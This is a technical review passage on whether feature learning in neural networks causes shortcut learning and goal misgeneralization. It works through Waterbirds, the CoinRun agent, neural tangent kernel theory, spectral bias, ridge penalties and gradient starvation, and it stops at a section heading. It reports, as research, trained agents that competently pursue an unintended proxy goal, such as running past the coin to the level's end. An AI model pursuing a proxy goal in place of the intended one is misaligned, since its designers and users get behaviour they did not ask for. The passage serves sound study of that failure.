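# Does feature learning cause goal misgeneralization?

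## What the question means: fixed features, learned features and unintended goals

A neural network can score well on its training data, or collect high reward in its training environment, by following a rule other than the one its designers meant to teach. When the network is a classifier, researchers call this shortcut learning. When it is an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, they call it goal misgeneralization. Both failures are hard to detect during training because the intended and unintended rules produce nearly the same outputs there.

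There are two broad explanations for goal misgeneralization. One is that the training data are often consistent with rules other than the intended one, so any learner might learn the wrong rule. The other is feature learning, in which a network builds new internal representations to suit its task instead of reweighting the ones it had at the start. The two are compatible, and much of the difficulty is in saying what feature learning would add to the first explanation.

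### A bird and a coin

The standard image example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

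The bird is the core feature, because it defines the task and stays predictive when conditions change. The background is a shortcut feature (called "spurious" in many papers), which predicts the label in training but not in general. The majority groups are the images on which the two features agree, and the minority groups are those on which they disagree. A network that relies on the background does well on average but badly on the minority groups, as Sagawa and colleagues found with an ordinary image classifier.

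*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different distribution (out-of-distribution, or OOD, data). The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the spurious correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. The survey also notes that relevance depends on the task. Someone sorting the pictures by habitat would count the background as relevant and the bird as the distraction, so the pixels alone can't show that the lake is the wrong feature to use.

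The agent example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

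Langosco and colleagues call the goal that the reward was meant to teach the intended objective, and the goal that the agent appears to pursue the behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralization requires that the two differ and that the agent stay competent. An agent that fell into the first pit would show a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. To make this definition precise, they compare how well two mixtures of policies explain the agent's path through the test environment. The policies in the first mixture each pursue some reward function, while those in the second are arbitrary, with no goal behind them. A case counts as goal misgeneralization if test reward is low and the goal-directed mixture gives the observed paths higher probability on average.

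The reward in CoinRun was correct because the agent received it only for collecting coins. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where the designers specify a flawed objective and the system exploits the flaw. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as a system competently pursuing an undesired goal even though the specification is correct.

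### What the data leave open

In both examples, two rules fit the training data almost equally well. In a toy problem from Geirhos and colleagues, at least three rules fit it perfectly. They trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes. Testing on more pictures made the same way could not have revealed this, because all three rules classify those pictures correctly.

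When several rules fit the data equally well, which one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, the sum of the assumptions built into it. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the choice of training data, the loss function and the optimization method. Their toy problem shows the effect of architecture, since a convolutional network (which applies the same filters at every position in an image) could not have used the location shortcut and would have learned a different rule from the same data.

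In real cases, two rules rarely fit the training data equally well. In Waterbirds, a rule that looks only at the background gets about 5% of the training images wrong, but a large network can still use the background for most images and memorize the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues found perfect training accuracy on every group, including the minority groups, and accuracy dropped only on new minority images. For agents, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if situations that distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal are rare enough in training, standard training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy, because such a policy is already close to optimal in expected reward.

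So the agent can learn a wrong rule, but this does not explain why it learns that rule rather than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralization: the training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy must track the reward in training but not later. They regard both conditions as necessary but not jointly sufficient, and say the outcome also depends on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. Their agents behaved the same way across random seeds. If the ambiguity of the training data were the only cause, one would expect some seeds to produce agents that go to the coin and others to produce agents that go to the far wall.

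Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar result for agents that had to choose between objects never paired in training. The training objective did not constrain those choices, but a single ranking of the objects for each agent predicted about 90% of the held-out comparisons. The agents therefore had systematic preferences that the training data did not determine. It is still unclear how much of those preferences comes from features changing during training.

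### From weights to a kernel

To ask whether features move, one needs a description of training in which they could stand still. Write f(x) for the output of a network on input x, taken as a single number, and θ for the list of all its weights. Training lowers a loss summed over examples xᵢ. Let rᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i; for half the squared error, this is the prediction minus the label. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

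Δθ = −η Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The output on any other input x then changes, to first order, by ∇f(x) · Δθ. Putting the one into the other gives the training equation:

fₜ₊₁(x) ≈ fₜ(x) − η Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ,  with  Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇fₜ(x) · ∇fₜ(x′).

The function K is the tangent kernel, or neural tangent kernel (NTK). *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it. K measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. If K is large between any two pictures with a lake in them, then training the network to call a gull over a lake a waterbird also pushes it toward calling a sparrow over a lake a waterbird. If K is instead large between pictures of similar birds, whatever the scenery, the same training step pushes the network toward calling a gull in a forest a waterbird.

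The training equation holds for any differentiable network, as long as the steps are small. What varies is whether K changes along the way. If it stays at its starting value K₀, training the network amounts to training its first-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

f̄(x) = f₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f₀(x).

Here ∇f₀(x) is a long list of numbers computed from x, one for each weight, and the list is settled before training begins. Training only chooses the coefficients θ − θ₀. This is linear regression, with an unusually large and odd set of fixed regressors, and it has an exact solution. For squared error, Jacot and colleagues show that the trained network predicts

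f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K₀⁻¹ (y − y₀),

where y holds the training labels, y₀ the network's initial outputs on the training inputs, K₀ the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs (the matrix must be invertible), and k(x) the kernel values between x and each of them. Once K₀ and the data are given, nothing is left to settle except the random starting function f₀. Any shortcut that such a network takes follows from the similarities it had on the first day.

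This is lazy training, also called the kernel regime. In rich training, also called feature learning, K instead changes to suit the task. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the kernel evolves toward the target function, which can greatly reduce the data needed when the initial kernel fits the task badly.

A two-layer network with no nonlinearity is enough to see the mechanism. Take f(x) = a(w · x), with one number a and one weight vector w. Its tangent kernel is

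K(x, x′) = a² (x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′).

As training stretches w along some direction of the input, the second term grows for pairs of inputs that agree in that direction, so later corrections spread along it more strongly. This helps if the direction represents the bird, but if it represents the lake, the network becomes more sensitive to lakes because it has already begun to use them. The algebra is the same in both cases, so the effect of feature learning on shortcuts is an empirical question as much as a theoretical one.

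### When the kernel stands still

One way to keep the kernel constant is to make the network infinitely wide. Jacot and colleagues consider fully connected networks in which the sum arriving at each unit is divided by √n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. As the layer widths go to infinity, K at the start of training converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, K doesn't change during training.

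The kernel barely changes in a wide network because no single unit has to move far enough to alter its own gradient. With n units, each weight has a gradient of order 1/√n and moves by about that much, and the n small contributions add up to a change in the output that doesn't shrink as n grows. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) derive the same result for one hidden layer by rough estimate, showing that as width grows, the kernel's initial size stays about the same while its rate of change goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues also tested finite networks of width 500 and 10,000. After 200 training steps, the narrower network's kernel had visibly grown, while the wider one's had hardly changed.

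This result depends on how the network is scaled, not on width alone. The 2022 survey *Neural Tangent Kernel*, which shares its short title with the original paper, notes that under the parameterization most practitioners use, the initial kernel diverges as the network widens. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argue that scale is the real cause. For a two-layer network of m units whose summed output is multiplied by a factor s(m), they show that training becomes lazy whenever m·s(m) grows without bound. A factor of 1/√m meets this condition, but the mean-field factor of 1/m does not, and with it the units keep moving however wide the network gets.

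Their general criterion applies to almost any model trained by gradient descent. Training is lazy when

‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²

is much smaller than 1. The first factor is the distance from the starting output to the labels. Df₀ is the slope of the output with respect to the weights, and D²f₀ its curvature. A small value means that the network can reach the labels before its slope has changed appreciably. Multiply the output by a number α, and slope and curvature both gain a factor of α. Since the slope enters squared, the whole expression falls as 1/α, provided the starting output stays bounded.

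This gives experimenters a dial. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, use it in this form: they replace the network f by

g(x) = f₀(x) + α (f(x) − f₀(x))

and divide the learning rate by α². Subtracting f₀ inside the bracket gives every version the same starting output. The gradient of g is α times that of f, so its kernel is α² times as large, and the reduced learning rate cancels this exactly. Outputs therefore begin to change at the same speed at every setting, while the weights move only 1/α as far. At α = 1 the network trains as usual. At α = 100 it is close to linear, and below 1 its features move more than usual. Other papers turn the dial the opposite way. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), for instance, it is a small value of the parameter γ that makes training lazy.

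Raising α can also make a network learn less overall, which complicates every experiment that varies α. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues trained a wide version of a standard convolutional network to 89.7% test accuracy in the ordinary way, but to only 61.7% at α = 10⁷. The second, lazy network also fit its training data poorly, with 61.0% accuracy. If such a network relied less on a shortcut, that might be because it had learned less of everything. To address this, George and colleagues compare lazy and ordinary runs when both have reached the same training loss.

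### Measuring how far features moved

A setting of α states an intention, and one still has to check what the network did. The most direct check is kernel alignment. Compute the tangent kernel between all pairs in a sample of inputs, once at the start and once at time t, and arrange the values in matrices K₀ and Kₜ. Then

alignment = Tr(Kₜ K₀) / (‖Kₜ‖ ‖K₀‖),

where Tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. It equals 1 if the kernel has kept its shape, even if it has doubled in size, and falls as the pattern of similarities changes. George and colleagues track two more quantities alongside it: the same alignment computed on the last hidden layer, and the share of units that keep their initial on-or-off state. In their CIFAR-10 runs all three stayed near 1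 at α = 100 and declined steadily at α = 1.

Alignment with the starting kernel shows that features changed but not what they changed toward, so some researchers compare the kernel with the labels. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, tested this measure and weight change on runs whose relative richness they already knew. Both distinguished richer from lazier runs less well than a measure of how easily the classes can be separated in the hidden layer. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) repeats the comparison and finds that late in training the two older measures can rank the runs in the wrong order. Claims about small differences in richness are therefore somewhat doubtful, but the difference between α = 1 and α = 100 is large enough that this problem doesn't affect it.

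Chou and colleagues raise a further problem that matters more here, which is that every measure of change ignores what the network had to begin with. They trained recurrent networks from different kinds of initial weights. All of them ended with classes about equally separable, but some started out much better organized and so needed to change less. A network can therefore be lazy because it already has useful features. Networks that have already been through a round of training are likely examples.

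### What "feature" refers to

The word "feature" has three meanings here. In the literature on shortcuts, a feature is a property of the input that a model can use, such as the lake or the shape of the beak. In kernel theory, it is usually an eigenfunction of K, a pattern of outputs across the data that training fits at its own independent rate. Jacot and colleagues show that with a constant kernel and squared error, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so the network fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. In research on the internals of networks, a feature is a direction in a hidden layer along which activity varies with some property of the input.

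Input properties, eigenfunctions and hidden directions need not correspond to one another. An eigenfunction on Waterbirds could mix lake colour with wing shape. When Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenfunctions for images of handwritten digits, the top one was almost constant, so it corresponded to no property of a digit. It is safest to use "feature" only for input properties and to call eigenfunctions and hidden directions by their own names.

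Much confusion comes from mixing up these senses. "The network learned the background feature" may mean that the network came to rely on the background. A network with a constant kernel can do that, as long as some combination of its initial gradients varies with the background. It may also mean that the network built a representation of the background that it did not have before. Only this second meaning involves feature learning, which a constant kernel rules out.

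Three similar-sounding set-ups need the same care.

| Set-up | Linear in the input? | Linear in the trained weights? | Tangent kernel during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network with two or more layers | Yes | No | Changes |
| Linearized network | Generally no | Yes | Constant |
| Frozen hidden layers, trained output layer | Generally no | Yes | Constant, from the output layer only |

A deep linear network computes only a linear function of its input, but its features change during training, as the small example with a and w showed. Theorists like it because it is the simplest model with feature learning. A linearized network, by contrast, has fixed features but can compute a nonlinear function of its input. Chizat and colleagues stress that it is linear in the gradient features ∇f₀(x), which depend nonlinearly on x.

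Freezing the hidden layers and training only the output layer also gives a linear model on fixed features, but a smaller one. The full tangent kernel has terms for every layer, and freezing removes all but the output layer's. An experiment with frozen layers is therefore not an exact substitute for one at large α. Experiments with frozen layers may also lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether the features were fixed at random values or after training on a million photographs.

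### Three claims

The claim that feature learning causes these failures can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The necessity claim, that shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization cannot occur without feature learning, is the strongest. It is also the easiest to refute, since one clean counterexample is enough. For classifiers, that would be a kernel method, or a randomly initialized network whose kernel alignment stays near 1 during training, that relies on the shortcut although the core feature was available to it. For agents, a counterexample is harder to establish, because an agent with fixed features would have to act competently in the new setting and pursue the proxy there. If it stops acting competently when the coin moves, that is a capability failure and is not evidence for or against the claim.

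Amplification is the claim that shortcuts may well arise with fixed features, but that a network relies on them more when its features move. Strong evidence against it would be that reliance on the shortcut stays level or falls as α decreases and features move more. The comparison has to hold the data, architecture and training loss equal, as the CIFAR-10 numbers show. The answer could also vary by dataset. If moving features increased reliance on the lake in one dataset and on the bird in another, the useful finding would be what determines which one they favor.

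The remaining claim, prior supply, concerns networks trained in stages, as nearly all systems of practical interest now are. On this view, an early stage learns the features, and a later stage causes goal misgeneralization by reweighting them, with little or no new feature learning. Two kinds of result would count against this view. If a network with random hidden layers relied on the same shortcut to the same extent, the failure would not have needed the features learned in the early stage. If the failure disappeared when experimenters froze the pretrained layers, the later stage must have been learning new features.

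Starting with learned features also limits what some experiments can show about whether feature learning is necessary. When George and colleagues varied α on Waterbirds, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced only its last layer. At α = 100 that network keeps the features it learned in earlier training, very possibly including good detectors for lakes and forests. Such a run can test whether further feature learning makes the shortcut worse, but not what a network would do if it had never learned features.

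## Theory with fixed features: shortcuts without feature learning

Kernel learners are the obvious place to look for a counterexample to the necessity claim, because the training equation can be solved by hand when the kernel is constant.

### Why some patterns come first

The exponential decay of error along each eigenfunction follows from the training equation in a few lines. Take squared error and a constant kernel. Write r for the list of errors on the training inputs and K for the matrix of kernel values between them. One step of gradient descent replaces r by

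r − ηKr = (I − ηK) r.

The matrix K is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. For each eigenvector v we have Kv = λv, and λ is never negative. Each step therefore multiplies the part of the error along v by 1 − ηλ, whatever happens along the other eigenvectors. After t small steps, the fraction of that error still left is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ηλt).

On Waterbirds, one such pattern might be high on most lake pictures and low on most forest pictures. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the network fits it ten times as fast. Researchers call this spectral bias. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the training of very wide networks splits into separate patterns, each fitted at a rate set by its eigenvalue. It also shows that when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the network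 learns smoother patterns more easily.

The result doesn't require infinite width, at least early in training. According to *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022), a network initially learns in the same order as the kernel even if its width grows only in proportion to the number of training examples. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot and colleagues had tested the predicted exponential curve on handwritten digits. Wider networks followed it more closely, though to the researchers' surprise, smaller networks seemed to converge faster.

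The exponential does not depend on whether a pattern is the intended one, so a shortcut is learned early whenever it lies along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue.

### Two features and a linear model

A small example shows how large the head start can be. Let the core feature c and the shortcut s each be +1 or −1. The label is c, and s equals c in 95% of cases. The learner sees the input x = (4s, c), in which the shortcut is four times as large as the core feature, much as a background fills more of a photograph than the bird does. The model is f(x) = w · x, starting from w = 0. Its tangent kernel, x · x′, does not depend on w, so it stays fixed during training.

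For a loss averaged over the data, the relevant eigenvalues are those of the matrix of average products of the inputs. The average of (4s)² is 16, that of c² is 1, and that of 4s·c is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The matrix

[16, 3.6; 3.6, 1]

has eigenvalues of about 16.8 and 0.18. With continuous-time gradient descent (gradient flow) on half the mean squared error, the output at time t is a(t)s + b(t)c, where

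a(t) = 0.87 (e^(−0.18t) − e^(−16.8t)),

b(t) = 1 − 0.95 e^(−0.18t) − 0.05 e^(−16.8t).

On the majority group s equals c, so the output in the direction of the correct label is a + b. On the minority group it is b − a, so the model is wrong whenever a > b.

| Time t | Weight on shortcut, a | Weight on core feature, b | Majority output, a + b | Minority output, b − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.89 | −0.72 |
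| 1 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.93 | −0.52 |
| 3.3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The model classifies the majority correctly almost at once. It gets every minority example wrong until t ≈ 3.3, about sixteen times as long as the majority output takes to reach 0.89. Stopping training at t = 1 would therefore give a model with 95% accuracy that gets every minority example wrong.

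The factor of four causes this. With inputs (s, c) and the same 95% agreement, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the minority output is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which rises slowly but is never negative. The shortcut predicts the label equally well in both versions, so its predictiveness cannot explain the difference.

If training continues, a(t) goes to zero and the final solution uses only c, so the shortcut is temporary for this learner. A convincing counterexample to the necessity claim needs a shortcut that remains when training ends.

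### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates the two quantities that the example varied. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in training, and availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. The researchers built artificial datasets in which they could set each independently.

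Each example has a shortcut value and a core value, drawn from bell curves centred on opposite sides of zero for the two classes. The sign of the core value matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut value matches it at most that often. To make an input, the experimenters multiply each value by its own random direction in 100 dimensions and add the results. They make a feature more available by amplifying it before the addition. In other runs they make it less available by "nesting" it, which means passing it through a random nonlinear network whose effect a model has to undo.

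The shortcut carries information about the label, so some reliance on it is sensible. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. They measure reliance by having each classifier label a grid of 900 probe points and comparing its labels with those that each feature alone would give.

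When the two features were equally predictive, their standard network (eight layers with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. In one illustrated case, the bias was 0.53. With the shortcut amplified 64 times and matching the label 85% of the time, bias grew with depth. ReLU and tanh units gave a larger bias than linear units with the same data and starting weights, and one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. Nesting the core feature more deeply also made models rely more on the shortcut.

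The same thing happened with images. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on a larger object than on a smaller one that predicted the label better. As the background became more predictive in pictures sampled from Waterbirds, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background and removing the background's colour each raised that accuracy.

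Most of these networks could change their features during training, so the experiments cannot show that a fixed kernel is enough to produce the bias. A deeper network might be more biased because its features change more or because its initial kernel is different. The theory in the same paper is more relevant because it treats a very wide two-layer network as kernel regression.

The amplifications of the shortcut and core features are aₛ and a_c, and their average values in the positive class, which rise with predictivity, are μₛ and μ_c. Hermann and colleagues expand the fitted function in the kernel's eigenfunctions. They rescale one input feature slightly and use successive derivatives to measure how much the function's shape changes. If the function is more sensitive to the more available feature, they count the network as biased toward that feature.

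In a linear network the kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Rescaling a feature changes the size of the fitted function but not its shape, so every derivative is zero for both features and there is no availability bias. The ReLU kernel has two such eigenfunctions, and rescaling changes the mixture. The two sensitivities agree up to the eighth derivative. At the ninth, their difference has the sign of

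aₛ²μₛ² − a_c²μ_c².

The network's preference thus depends on the product of availability and predictivity. When the features are equally predictive, the ReLU network always favours the more available one. For a shortcut that is right 85% of the time and a core feature that is right 90% of the time, μₛ is about 1.04 and μ_c about 1.28. Amplifying the shortcut by a factor of a little over 1.24 is then enough to make the network favour it.

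The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples in each class lie close together. Because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative, it shows the direction of the bias but gives little idea of its size. Even so, the features stay fixed throughout the derivation, and the bias is present in the fitted function rather than only temporarily during training.

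### Majority groups and the spread of the data

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) appear to disagree, because they find a preference for shortcuts in linear networks too. They model the training data as clusters. Large clusters hold the examples on which shortcut and label agree, and small clusters hold the exceptions. Each cluster k has a share πₖ of the data, a mean μₖ and the same variance σₖ² in every direction.

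With the linear kernel x · x′, each eigenfunction is the inner product of the input with a fixed direction. Directions that point toward large clusters have larger eigenvalues. If the cluster means are perpendicular and have length one, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is πₖ plus the average variance, so the network learns the majority clusters faster.

Lim and colleagues then work out how much each direction contributes once training has finished. For squared error, with perpendicular means, the size of its weight is

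wₖ = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (σ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²),

where σ² is the variance averaged over clusters. Suppose that two majority clusters hold 45% of the data each and two minority clusters hold 5% each, with means of length one. At a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.45/0.95 = 0.47 for a majority direction and 0.05/0.55 = 0.09 for a minority direction. At a variance of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83.

Whether the preference lasts therefore depends on how spread out the examples are. In tight clusters, the network eventually fits the minority nearly as strongly as the majority, but much later (the eigenvalues are 0.46 and 0.06). In loose clusters, the eigenvalues are closer (0.95 and 0.55), but the final weights differ by a factor of five. A pattern's learning speed is thus an unreliable guide to its final influence. Lim and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that eigenvalues grow with the length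 of a cluster's mean while the final weight can shrink with it.

This is also why the two papers are compatible. The theorem of Hermann and colleagues assumes very little spread. As σ² goes to zero in the formula above, πₖ cancels, so cluster size stops mattering. With almost no spread, their data shrink to two points, one for each class, and contain no examples on which the features disagree. The papers also define bias differently. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that of the best classifier. The weights of 0.47 and 0.09 come from the best linear fit to the clustered data, so a linear network that reaches this fit has no bias by their measure, but it still fails on the minority if the clusters change size after training.

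Lim and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds in neural networks by measuring how strongly different labellings of the data align with the top eigenvectors of a network's kernel. In a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA (celebrity face photos), shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels. However, they had found the shortcut labels from the network's own predictions, so some alignment with its kernel is unsurprising. They ran a cleaner test on handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner that predicted the label. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels increased its alignment with the kernel of a two-layer network.

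### Ridge penalties, explicit and implicit

In Lim and colleagues' formula, the variance σ² has exactly the same effect as a ridge penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights, times a constant β, to the loss. The penalty limits learning most along directions with small eigenvalues, the directions a learner needs to fit the exceptions.

Adding one to the two-feature example makes the shortcut permanent. Minimizing the mean squared error plus β‖w‖² gives a minority output of

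(3.04 − 13.4β) / (3.04 + 17β + β²).

This is negative for any β above about 0.23. At β = 0.3, the fully trained model puts a weight of 0.52 on s and 0.41 on c, and it is wrong on every minority example. Its features stayed fixed during training, and the input included the core feature, which predicts the label perfectly.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study the general case. Each input has a core part and a spurious part, and the label depends only on the core part. To measure how much a model relies on the spurious part, they replace the core part with one from an unrelated example, as if pasting a truck over the boat in a picture of a boat at sea. If the output still varies with the original label, the model must be using the spurious part.

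Without a penalty, and with enough data to determine the weights, linear regression has zero reliance on the spurious part of the input on average. As the penalty grows, reliance rises from zero, then falls once the penalty is strong enough to shrink the outputs toward zero. Reliance also tends to be larger when the spurious part is simple, meaning that a few directions account for most of its variation. Bombari and Mondelli checked this on photographs of boats and trucks. When they evened out the background's variation across directions, the model relied on the background less.

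They also prove that, if the training set is large enough and the variation in the core part is evenly spread, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where reliance on the shortcut is still increasing. Someone who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut. That choice is correct for such data, because the background helps predict the label as long as the boats keep appearing on water.

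Neural networks often rely on shortcuts with no penalty at all, and Bombari and Mondelli trace this to the nonlinearity. They analyse a random features model, which is a network with a frozen random hidden layer and a trained output layer. When it has far more hidden units than training examples, and the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension, its predictions match those of linear regression with an extra ridge penalty. With no explicit penalty, the hidden one is

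(input dimension / number of examples) × (nonlinear part of the activation / linear part),

where both parts are sums of squared coefficients in a standard polynomial expansion. The nonlinear part acts like independent noise on each example, which is why its effect resembles that of the variance in the clusters.

With 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, tanh units give a hidden penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the shortcut. An almost linear activation gives a penalty of about 0.005, and the reliance nearly disappeared. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that nonlinear networks are biased where linear ones are not. But the random features model can learn only linear functions in this regime, so the result does not cover tasks with a linear shortcut and a nonlinear core feature.

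### Gradient starvation

The parts of the error along different eigenvectors don't affect one another under squared error, but they do under cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. For labels of ±1, each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the output multiplied by the correct label. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training, when m = 0, to 0.007 at m = 5. Once a shortcut classifies the majority of examples confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the network barely learns their other predictive features.

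This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from earlier work. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally and proves that it occurs in a network in the kernel regime with weak weight decay and two slightly coupled eigenvector patterns, one stronger than the other. In this setting, increasing the strength of the stronger pattern reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper argues that the reasoning extends to more than two patterns.

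The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the outputs, which stops the network from becoming ever more confident based on one pattern. In one experiment, the colour of handwritten digits predicted the label in training and mostly predicted the opposite label at test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% and one with the penalty scored 68.4%, where label noise capped the possible score at 75%. The network with the penalty still used colour, and when only colour was available it did as badly as the ordinary one (9.4%), but it had also learned the shapes. On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, from 40% to 83%.

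The theory covers fixed features, but the networks in these tests could change theirs, so the gains do not confirm that starvation works the same way outside the kernel regime. The tuning was also generous, since every method had access to the test environment on the digits and the CelebA variant had four separately tuned settings.

Lim and colleagues dispute how much the loss function explains. They prove for linear networks that as the output penalty grows, the decision boundary under cross-entropy approaches the one under squared error. Adding the penalty to squared error does not move the boundary, so a network that prefers the majority clusters under squared error will still prefer them with the penalty. This evidence suggests that starvation is one cause of shortcuts with fixed features, and that removing it leaves other causes in place.

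### When training contains no exceptions

In every case so far, either some training data contradicted the shortcut or the core feature predicted better than the shortcut did. CoinRun had neither, because the coin was always beside the wall. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues study this situation in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), using functions whose input bits are +1 or −1. They hold out every example of a certain kind and train on the rest. Many functions fit the training data perfectly, and they ask which one training produces.

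Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, and the degree of a product is the number of bits in it. Abbe and colleagues prove that a random features model approaches the function that fits the training data with the least weight on high-degree products. Suppose the intended rule is the product x₁x₂, and a third bit x₃ always equals that product in training. The model will learn x₃, which has degree one, rather than x₁x₂, which has degree two.

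Or suppose the rule is x₁x₂ and training never includes the case where both bits are −1. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has no product term, fits all the other cases. On the missing case it gives −3, but the correct answer is +1.

Fixed features again explain the result. With d input bits, the typical squared overlap between a random hidden unit and a product of k bits is about 1/dᵏ, so building a high-degree product from such units takes very large output weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, so it avoids those products whenever a substitute with smaller weights fits the data. Morwani and colleagues (2023) also prove that lazy networks with one hidden layer are biased toward simple features.

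The theorem applies when the target depends on only a few of the many input bits and the activation function can express each degree properly. With ReLU units, the preference for low-degree solutions holds in a weaker form. With a purely quadratic activation, single bits have no advantage over products of two bits. In experiments with 15 bits, the random features model came very close to the predicted low-degree solutions.

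### Necessity and amplification

Feature learning is not necessary for shortcut learning. The ridge example is a counterexample, and the same failure occurs in random features models, which are nonlinear in their inputs. These results don't settle whether feature learning is necessary for goal misgeneralization, because none of these learners acts in an environment or has skills it could keep while pursuing the wrong goal.

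Whether feature learning amplifies shortcut reliance remains open, because a theorem about a constant kernel doesn't compare it with one that changes during training. In some cases the change should make no difference. The final weights that Lim and colleagues derive are those of the best linear fit, so a deep linear network that reaches this fit relies on the majority to the same degree, however much its features changed during training.

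Abbe and colleagues also trained other architectures on their bit functions. A transformer had about as strong a bias toward low-degree solutions as the random features model. The bias was weaker in a four-layer network and in a two-layer network with mean-field scaling, which lets hidden units change during training however wide the network is. Both networks kept part of the intended high-degree rule. Feature learning may have reduced the bias, but the models differed in architecture and training as well as in how much their features changed.

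LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, group the work of Hermann and colleagues with studies of random features and kernel regimes, and argue that these linearized settings leave the mechanism in nonlinear networks unexplained. A fixed kernel can give a shortcut an early advantage and make that advantage permanent, but it cannot make the network more sensitive to the shortcut during training. How the kernel changes determines whether sensitivity grows, and whether it grows more for shortcuts than for core features.

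## Theory with moving features: how one feature can suppress another

With a fixed kernel and squared error, a network learns each pattern at a constant rate. If the kernel changes during training, the rate can depend on how much of the pattern the network has already learned, so one pattern's small early lead over another can become a large one.

### One model, two solutions

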